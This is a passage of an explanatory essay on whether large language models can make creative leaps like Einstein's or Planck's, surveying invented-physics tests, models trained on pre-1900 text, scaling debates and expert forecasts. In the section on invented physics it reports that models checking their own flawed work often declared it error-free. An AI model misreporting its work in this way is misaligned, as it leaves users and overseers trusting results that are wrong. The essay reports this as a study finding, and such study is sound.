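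*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two published replies to Zahavy that also question whether the jump needs a body. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the theory can be reached in other ways, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1911, and Feynman already knew the answer. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, which a diagram or formula can reveal without any physical interaction. The equivalence of inertial and gravitational mass fits that description well.

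*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives further examples from particle physics. It examines eight episodes in which physicists formed new concepts, and finds that in four of them a mathematical requirement came first and the experiment followed years later. Without something like the Higgs boson, for instance, the theory would have given one reaction a probability above 100%. That impossible result is a reason to propose a new particle, and the reasoning does not depend on imagining any sensation.

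Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems world models, which simulate physical surroundings. He distinguishes these from ordinary video generators, which may show an apple falling just because apples usually fall in their training videos. A system like Google DeepMind's Genie lets a user act inside the generated world, so an AI could cut the cable of a simulated elevator and see what happens.

Nwadike and colleagues have a more detailed plan. An LLM would write out its reasoning as usual, but at a few points it would call a video generator to make a short clip of the situation in question. It would treat the clip as a hypothesis to examine, not as an answer. Training would reward correct final answers and could subtract a small penalty for each clip, so that the model learned to generate clips only when they helped. This is a design, and it would be built largely from existing tool-calling LLMs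 and video generators.

Neither proposal addresses the hardest part, translating simulation into axioms, which Zahavy himself calls the critical bottleneck. A simulator trained on ordinary video would show objects falling together in an accelerating box, but Newton's theory predicts that too. Einstein's achievement was the conclusion he drew from this known phenomenon. A better simulator would produce more material to translate into axioms, but the system would still need a way to translate it.

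He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. If he is right, LLMs lack something that physics requires. That would not show that they lack what a great poet has, and premise 3 depends on a single ability being behind all of the best creative work.

### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree that LLMs cannot jump but give a different reason. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 was studying the radiation from a blackbody, an idealised object that absorbs all the light that reaches it. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit, so the total would be infinite. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

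$$E = h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ is a constant. At high frequencies, a single unit is larger than the heat energy typically available, so the object rarely emits one and the total stays finite.

Balani and Panda argue that Planck did not need to imagine any bodily experience. In their account, he gave up a classical assumption because an infinite prediction was too costly to tolerate. They conclude that a physical system can produce a really new axiom only if being wrong costs it something:

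$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the system's error and $E_{\text{cost}}$ is the energy the computation uses, so the condition requires bigger errors to use more energy. An LLM with fixed weights does not meet it, because a wrong answer takes no more energy to generate than a right one. As evidence, they cite tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It got 100% of questions right when it could recall established results and 17% when it had to extrapolate, yet its uncertainty about the next word, measured by the spread of its probabilities, was almost the same in both cases.

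The example is good evidence against the need for a body, but data played a larger part in Planck's discovery than Balani and Panda's argument suggests. Planck was trying to account for new measurements of radiation, and he had a formula that fitted them before he had an explanation. The infinite prediction was not called the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911. Balani and Panda themselves quote him as saying that he had to find a theoretical interpretation "at any cost".

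The proposed condition is also doubtful. The hardships Balani and Panda describe are years of failed work and, for Planck's predecessor Ludwig Boltzmann, professional isolation, but nobody has shown that Planck's brain used more energy when he was wrong. Errors can also use extra computing power in an ordinary program, such as one that makes an LLM keep trying until a proof checker accepts its answer. The test results show that a model's word probabilities are a poor guide to its accuracy, which is a weakness in judging its own work, but not that it could never propose a new rule. Balani and Panda suggest building a system that meets their condition and checking whether it forms better hypotheses, but they have not done so.

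### Altered rules and invented physics

Direct tests of abduction give mixed results. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave models two versions of a formal system, such as a simple mathematical language for defining functions, where the second version might have different rules. The models often recognised that the rules had changed but had trouble identifying which ones. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them.

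Zhang tested three models from the first half of 2026 on invented physics, where no textbook could contain the answer. In one imaginary world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nobody pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in a world, inferred rules from them, restated the rules precisely, and used them to predict what would happen in new situations. A model passed only if it succeeded at every stage.

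| World | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 |

In Decay World, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to the formulas of real physics. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reviewed its own work and reported no errors.

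Passing 6 of 15 runs is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of finding unfamiliar laws. The failures in Decay World suggest that the ability is unreliable and that models have trouble setting aside familiar theories, as scientists are often said to. However, Zhang selected the relevant observations, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which facts about gravity mattered.

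### Recognising a reinterpretation without the names

A model may also seem to understand a past discovery because it has read about it. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reported a small test of this, using an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The model saw two rival theories and had to say which was a reinterpretation, meaning that it kept the same predictions with less structure. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Three episodes came from the history of science, and the researchers made up two more. They ran each episode 12 times under each of three conditions.

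| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Special relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that, on these episodes, the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging the theories. Relativity seems to be an exception that supports this, because its formula, with the square root of $1 - v^2$, is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding the relativity trials, the model was right only about 35% of the time when the names were hidden.

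But recall cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's score also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two made-up episodes, which had no history to remember. Meaningful names probably helped it understand what each theory was about, as they would help a person. The test also covered only five episodes, and the model is much weaker than the leading ones. The result is still a good reason to distrust any apparent rediscovery by a model trained on the history, which is why researchers have begun to train models without it.

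### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to an actual attempt at the Einstein test. It has 3.29 billion parameters and, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description published with one version, it learned from 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and example questions and answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The prompts presented evidence that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as light knocking electrons out of a metal (the photoelectric effect), and the model had to reason about why that physics failed.

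This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The score indicates partial success at explaining the contradictions, but the description omits how he calculated it and what a full theory would score. The task was much easier than Einstein's or Planck's because the prompts supplied the puzzling observations and the model had been trained to treat the old physics as wrong.

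*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard base model's training text included some material from after 1900, and Hla built a separate version with stricter filtering. He also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before special relativity. That makes it better suited than a 1911 model to testing whether a model can make the jump to special relativity.

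talkie, a larger model, shows how difficult it is to keep later knowledge out. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe how they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but talkie could still say that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. It also knew some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

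Such leaks have several sources. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern document, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Most old text exists only on paper, and the best software for transcribing it sometimes inserts modern facts. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during this training, and a smaller version of talkie came out writing in the style of internet lists.

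talkie cannot take the Einstein test, because general relativity was 15 years old by its cutoff. Levine and colleagues propose other targets, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They have already tested whether it can learn to program from examples, although its training text predates digital computers. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. The solutions were all single lines or small changes to an example, such as turning a plus into a minus to decode a message that the example had encoded. This is a modest kind of generalisation, but it improved slowly as the models got larger.

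### Why small models settle little

A failure by GPT-1900 or talkie would be almost no evidence for or against premise 3. Both are far smaller than the leading models, and an LLM of their size could not have produced the unit-distance proof even if it had been trained on modern text. Capability can also appear suddenly from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's Erdős problems.

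There may not be enough old text to train a bigger historical model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Poor transcription makes the shortage worse. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised that to 70%. A cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text. Matching a 2026 model would require a way to learn more from the same material, or large amounts of artificial text and practice problems free of modern physics.

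A fair experiment would need a control. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but text from the web, and found that talkie did worse on average. For the Einstein test, researchers could similarly train a twin on text that includes general relativity and test whether it can do calculations with the theory. The historical model's failure to invent the theory would be informative only if the twin did well, because a model that cannot use the theory even after training on it could not be expected to invent it.

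### What would make a pass convincing

A pass would be striking, but it would be easy to get one by accident. Even a few pages about the theory in the training text could be enough, so the researchers would first have to show that none had leaked in, for example by questioning the model about events and discoveries after the cutoff. They would also have to avoid using a modern LLM to write practice questions or grade answers during training, since the LLM could reward steps towards a theory that was in its own training data.

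Prompts can give away the answer too. Asking what a person would feel while falling from a roof gives the model Einstein's starting point, and asking whether space might be curved gives it the conclusion. Even telling it that Newton's theory is wrong gives it a clue that Einstein's contemporaries lacked. A neutral prompt might ask for the most important unsolved problem in physics and the best solution to it. The researchers should also report every attempt, because a physicist who picked one promising page out of thousands would have made part of the discovery.

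Finally, the model should have to produce numbers. In 1911, Einstein used the equivalence principle to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight, and got half the value that his finished theory gives. A model that merely elaborated on the published idea would probably repeat the smaller figure, so deriving the larger one, and Mercury's 43 arcseconds as well, would show that the model had done much more than suggest a link between gravity and acceleration.

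The only complete protection against leaks is to ask for a theory that nobody has found yet, such as one that reconciles gravity with quantum mechanics. The answer can't be in the training text, and nobody writing the prompt could hint at it. But nobody could grade the answer right away. Astronomers did not confirm Einstein's prediction about starlight until 1919, and a new theory of quantum gravity could take far longer to test.

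## One breakthrough, several or none

Premise 4 is that today's models lack only one thing that the greatest scientific and artistic work requires, and that it will arrive as a breakthrough. Not everyone who doubts today's models agrees. Some people expect one missing idea, others two or three, and others a long series of small advances, while some think developers only need to keep scaling the methods they have.

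### Deutsch's missing idea

The best-known argument that AGI needs a single new idea is *Creative blocks*, a 2012 *Aeon* essay by the physicist David Deutsch. By AGI he meant a program that can think as people do. He argued that it must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, but that sixty years of research had brought it no closer. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, progress requires a major advance in our understanding of thought, and philosophers will have to help.

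For Deutsch, creativity is the ability to make explanations. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating scientific theories as bold conjectures, which evidence can test but cannot supply. In the earlier essay, Deutsch gives the example that for decades, every year he saw on a calendar began with 19. Someone who only extended the pattern would have expected it to continue, but Deutsch expected the year 2000 because he knew how calendars work.

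He then argued that programmers cannot produce this ability in the usual way. They can specify a temperature converter by listing some inputs and the correct outputs, but not a program that finds a new explanation of dark matter, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them. He concluded that creativity is "qualitatively different" from everything else computers do. In his view, a system either has it or lacks it, so better chess or translation programs are not partial progress towards it.

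Deutsch found it plausible that only one idea is missing, because the DNA of humans and chimpanzees differs very little and whatever makes people creative must fit into that small difference. The idea would, however, have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

A programmer can write a test for an answer without knowing the answer, which weakens the argument about specification. Nobody gave OpenAI's model a list of acceptable disproofs of the unit-distance conjecture, but mathematicians could recognise a correct one, and Lean can check proofs automatically. Deutsch's argument is more convincing for dark matter, because no program can reliably judge whether an explanation is good. The same difficulty in judging results arises for poetry.

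The biological argument also supports the rival view that evolution produced human creativity partly by scaling up the brain. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a small genetic change could have enlarged it without adding any new principle.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks*, a commenter replied that creativity must involve some kind of search, so researchers need better search and learning algorithms. The commenter added that there is no shortcut, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no search method beats the others on average across all possible problems. But real problems have regularities that a good method can exploit, so the theorem rules out neither a large breakthrough nor many small ones.

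The claim that creativity is all or nothing is harder to test. In Zhang's experiment with invented physics, models worked out unfamiliar laws in some runs but not in others, which looks like a partial ability. Deutsch could reply that people who can create explanations also fail most of the time. He could also say that the models were not explaining anything, but then he would need to say what result would change his mind.

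### Hassabis and LeCun on what is missing

Demis Hassabis told Big Technology in early 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", though he left open whether scaling could be enough. He uses "AGI" to mean a system with all human cognitive abilities, including invention. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he has described the missing breakthroughs as "transformer-level", comparing them to the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

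The first ability he names is continual learning. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he compares today's models to a goldfish, because nothing a model looks up changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers could keep training a model on each day's experience, but training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

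His second candidate is better memory, which would keep the important parts of what a model has read instead of storing everything. The third is long-term planning. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* adds consistency across tasks. One or two breakthroughs would then have to fix four weaknesses, and heise online reports that he expects several breakthroughs. One method might fix more than one weakness, since a system that learned continually would also remember more. Unless one does, his list better supports the claim that several methods are missing than it supports premise 4.

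It is also unclear how much creative work depends on these methods. GPT-6 Astra solved several open Erdős problems without learning continually in Hassabis's sense, and an agent can keep notes between sessions. But notes may not be enough for a poet who develops a style over twenty years. Continual learning could matter much more for developing a body of work than for proving a single theorem.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is more pessimistic about LLMs. When he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that scaling them up would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2026, he still thought they were not a viable path. In his view, a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to predict the effects of its actions and make plans.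 He wants it to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, because most details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and irrelevant. His argument is close to Zahavy's case for world models.

LeCun claims that scaling alone will not suffice and that LLMs are the wrong foundation. Many people who build LLMs could accept the first claim, since they also keep changing their training methods. The recent proofs are evidence against the second claim as it applies to mathematics, but they are little evidence either way about robots, or about art and science that depend on close observation of the physical world.

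### Hanson's many small advances

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI would advance through a few large breakthroughs. Hanson thought it would not, because most economic and technical progress comes from many small innovations and he saw no reason for AI to be different. He thought a capable mind depends more on a large stock of knowledge and many useful tools than on a few deep principles.

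Small improvements can add up to a large one. If each of a hundred advances makes a system 5% better and their effects multiply, the total improvement is

$$1.05^{100} \approx 131$$

The final system would be about 131 times as good as the first, although nobody would call any of the hundred steps a breakthrough.

Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, arguing that a modest change to the brain had enabled people to build cities and reach the Moon. An AI that could improve its own design might make a similar leap, and one project could then get far ahead of everyone else.

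The history of LLMs gives each of them some support. A fairly simple, general design worked for many tasks, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But it needed an enormous amount of human knowledge in the form of text, and no project has gained a large lead over all the others. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were so close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, that their margins of error overlapped.

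The same index gives a rough idea of how lumpy progress has been. In Epoch AI's published scores, the record rose in twelve steps from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The largest step, when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini, was 5.9 points, or about a fifth of the total rise. This fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, but companies release models often, so the gains from a single big idea could be spread over several releases.

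### Sutton and the case for scaling

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which make use of more computing power eventually win by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their systems. This helped at first, but then progress slowed. As computers became cheaper, systems that relied on search and learning overtook theirs, which was a bitter lesson for the researchers because their own expertise turned out to matter so little.

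Sutton's essay is about which ideas last, though people often cite it as evidence that no more ideas are necessary. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and somebody had to invent good versions of them. AlphaZero needed a new way of combining the two before it could use thousands of chips. Sutton has also criticised LLMs for learning to imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

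The more direct case for scaling comes from measurements. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that an LLM's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, provided they also increase the model's size and data appropriately:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error (the "loss") and $C$ is the computing power used for training. Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. The pattern held over a more than million-fold range, so developers could predict roughly how well a larger model would do before building it. They have since found that performance also improves when a model spends longer on each problem, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Erdős problems.

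Supporters of scaling can add that sceptics have often said LLMs would never acquire some ability, and a later model has then acquired it. This is good reason to distrust confident claims about what LLMs cannot do, but it does not show that every remaining gap will close in the same way. Kaplan's formula predicts errors about the next word, not the quality of a novel. Some weaknesses also seem to persist in much better models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, newer models still mostly compared time to a river.

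Money may also influence the debate. Fortune points out that optimistic predictions from people such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on hardware and energy. The predictions could still be right, but the views of researchers without a stake in the spending are a useful check on them.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

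In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The wording covers all current approaches, not just LLMs. The association ran the survey for a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI 2025). About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

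The 76% is probably based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, states that 36% answered the questions on its topic and warns that these respondents were self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is based on roughly 170 to 260 answers.

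The survey is still evidence that many researchers did not expect scaling to be enough. But the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason were only just appearing. Among respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods, a different tradition of AI that manipulates explicit facts and rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. OpenAI says its model later disproved the unit-distance conjecture without such methods.

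The result does not support premise 4 over its rivals either, because someone who expects a hundred small advances and someone who expects a single breakthrough would both answer that scaling is unlikely to succeed. The Decoder reports that the panel found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory (memory of particular events), a list that closely resembles Hassabis's. The panel left open whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

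### Was the transformer a breakthrough?

Applying the word "breakthrough" to past advances is one way to check whether it is precise enough to use in a prediction. To meet the definition, an advance must raise capability across many domains, and scaling alone must not have been enough to produce it.

The transformer is the obvious candidate. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward, which made training slow and often lost information from early in the text. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, using a calculation called attention:

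$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

The network learns to compute three lists of numbers for each word. The query $q_i$ represents what kind of context is relevant to word $i$, the key $k_j$ represents what kind of context word $j$ provides, and the value $v_j$ is the information that word $j$ contributes. The closer the match between query and key, the larger the weight $a_{ij}$. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each query, keeps the numbers in a manageable range. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it".

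The transformer clearly raised capability across many domains, including text, images, music and proteins. It is less certain whether older networks could have achieved the same results with more computing power. They also improved with scale, but they made poor use of long texts and of chips that do many calculations at once. A much larger budget might have produced some of the same progress, so the transformer was partly a breakthrough in making scaling affordable.

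The transformer was also less of a single idea than it seems in retrospect. Translation programs had used attention since 2014, alongside a method that processed text word by word. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) removed the word-by-word method and kept attention. Its main result was a gain of about two points on a standard 100-point measure of translation quality. Hardly anyone could have known then that models with the same design would later write sonnets. People recognised most of the design's importance only after larger models succeeded.

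### Training models to reason

The second candidate is using reinforcement learning to teach LLMs to reason. A model writes out a long series of steps before answering a problem. A program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model of this type, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method with its R1 model in January 2025. In one experiment, DeepSeek's training raised a model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition.

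This improvement did not come from computing power alone. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's records, about 82% of the computation behind R1 went into the initial training of its base model, and only about 15% into the training that turned it into R1. Using that 15% for more training in text prediction would not have improved competition mathematics nearly as much. The method therefore meets the part of the definition that requires more than scaling.

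But most of its ingredients already existed. AlphaZero had used reinforcement learning, and researchers had known since 2022 that LLMs do better when they write out their reasoning. The new part was making them work together on a large scale. The method needs a way to check answers, so it suits mathematics and programming much better than poetry. Whether it counts as a breakthrough depends on whether "many domains" means many kinds of technical problem or includes the arts.

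### The acceleration of 2024

If reasoning models were a breakthrough, a chart of progress should show it. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

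The best-fitting break is on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and the 90% confidence interval ends on 19 August. These dates seem too early for the simplest explanation, that reasoning models sped up progress. Progress may have sped up for some other reason, or the early date may be a side effect of the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models had raised the record by three points at once in September and then improved at the faster rate, the later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one in April.

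Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that allows for a jump. It compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability by how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting reasoning models separately from other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish a sudden break. In a separate discussion of its index, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a method with one breakpoint assumes.

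The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual programming tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change might have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have put the most effort and where programs can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to creative writing.

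People also disagree about what the points on the index mean. *General capability*, a forum post, compares them with IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that people design new benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do. A change in slope could therefore reflect the choice of tests as well as a change in the models.

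Within a few months in 2024, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computing power for each answer. These changes support one another, since an hour of computing power is worth buying if a model can reason usefully for that long. They seem better described as several connected improvements than as one breakthrough or more computing power alone. The index cannot show how much each contributed.

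### The danger of a circular answer

Suppose a machine writes a novel in 2030 that critics rank with the best of the decade. Its developers have recently given it a new kind of memory, ten times as much computing power and feedback from a thousand editors. A believer in premise 4 could call the memory the breakthrough. Without the new memory, the same person could have called the editors' feedback the breakthrough instead. If people use the word for whatever came just before success, premise 4 can never be wrong and predicts nothing.

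Supporters of scaling can make the opposite mistake of counting every new training method as part of scaling, so that by definition no breakthrough was ever necessary. Someone who holds Deutsch's position could similarly dismiss each new achievement as not really creative because the missing idea has not arrived yet.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by removing one ingredient at a time and retraining the system, which they call an ablation. But the results can be hard to interpret when ingredients depend on each other. If the novel-writing system scores 40 without the new memory or the feedback, 45 with either one, and 80 with both, then removing either one from the full system lowers the score by 35 points. Each appears to account for nearly all of the 40-point improvement, and nothing about the system makes one of them the real breakthrough.

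### Evidence to collect in advance

A fair test would have to begin before the success. Researchers would choose a fixed set of creative tasks in several fields, such as short stories, songs and research proposals, and recruit experts to judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. They would write down which method they expected to matter and how large an improvement would count as a breakthrough. They would then compare systems with and without the method, using the same amount of computing power and data. The four positions predict different results:

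| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One missing idea | Scaling hardly helps in any field until one new method raises scores in all of them | Fields improve at different times and for different reasons |
| One or two more breakthroughs | One or two methods named in advance close most of the gap | The methods arrive but creative work hardly improves |
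| Many small advances | No method closes more than a small part of the gap | One method closes most of the gap in several fields |
| Scaling alone | Larger models trained by the same methods reach scores that researchers predicted from smaller ones | Scores level off below the best human work until the method changes |

The evidence so far is only a rough substitute for this test, but it does not support the view that a single idea is missing. Models matched the best mathematicians on some stated problems, using methods that depend on checking answers, while their fiction and humour lagged behind. A single idea that made all kinds of creativity possible at once should have produced more even progress. Deutsch could still reply that nobody has found the idea he means, and that the proofs came from something else.

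Hassabis has made his view easier to test by naming the missing methods in advance. Researchers could start with continual learning. They could give two copies of a model the same year of reading, writing and criticism, let one update its weights and the other only keep notes, and ask expert judges to compare their later work. If the first copy developed and the second kept repeating itself, that would be good evidence that at least one of the breakthroughs he names is needed.

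## Forecasts of creative machines

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech to American operations researchers that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a digital computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules excluded it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. People then regarded all three as signs of high intelligence. A fourth prediction concerned theories in psychology.

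Each of the three forecasts was based on an existing program. Simon and Newell had worked on a chess program and on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic. A computer at the University of Illinois had composed a string quartet. Simon and Newell also expected machines to become general. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their belief that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". But they gave no date for this beyond "a visible future", so they do not seem to have thought that machines had to become general before they could succeed at chess, theorems and music.

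All three predictions failed by the deadline. The strongest chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. One chess programmer, whose recollections appear in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read about the program behind the chess forecast and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". Machines did eventually do what Simon and Newell expected, or something close to it:

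| Prediction | Fulfilled | By | Kind of system | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997 | Deep Blue | Narrow | About 30 |
| Important new theorem | Arguably 1996 | EQP | Narrow | About 29 |
| | Clearly by 2026 | OpenAI's unit-distance model | General-purpose | About 59 |
| Music of aesthetic value | Arguably by 1995 | Cope's EMI | Narrow | About 28 |

Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov but not his title, which he kept until 2000. The championship is a contest between people, so the forecast's exception for rules that bar computers seems to apply. EQP, an automatic theorem prover, settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether that theorem was important, but there is much less doubt about the importance of the unit-distance disproof. The music forecast is the hardest to judge,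 because one of EMI's mazurkas fooled experts, but a good imitation of Chopin may not be what Simon and Newell had in mind.

Narrow systems therefore fulfilled the chess prediction and arguably the other two. Anyone who had expected all three to come true only after general AI would have been wrong about chess by decades. The three successes came within about two years of one another, but the programs had little in common apart from running on faster computers, which suggests that no single breakthrough produced them.

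### When researchers expect a bestseller or a hit song

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016, and its questions have stayed nearly identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. Its list of milestones includes several creative ones:

- writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list
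- composing a song good enough for the US Top 40
- producing a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

A milestone counts as reached when a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so the milestone for writing a novel can be reached without anyone publishing one.

In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecasts gave AI an even chance of writing a bestseller by 2049. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they gave AI at least an even chance of producing, by 2028, a song that listeners could not distinguish from a new song by a popular musician. Both groups' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were much later. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply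 than human workers. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached 50% for HLMI and for the full automation of all occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate most of the mathematical results of 2026.

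Respondents expected AI to write the bestseller 12 years before HLMI in the 2016 forecasts, and the song about 19 years before it in 2023. HLMI covers every task, including writing a bestseller, so a consistent person cannot expect HLMI first. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than the order. If respondents thought that one breakthrough would make every task possible, they should have put most of the hard tasks close together, just before HLMI.

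A defender of the four-premise argument could reply that the breakthrough might come in 2045, produce a bestseller by 2049, and still need another 12 years to yield cheap robots that can do every physical job. This could explain the dates from 2016. It explains the song forecast less convincingly, because respondents in 2023 expected the song within about five years but gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2027.

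The changes between surveys also suggest that respondents do not treat HLMI and creative milestones as one event. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier, while their dates for the 32 specific milestones, including creative ones, moved only about a year earlier on average. Respondents who thought that writing a bestseller required HLMI should have moved both dates by similar amounts.

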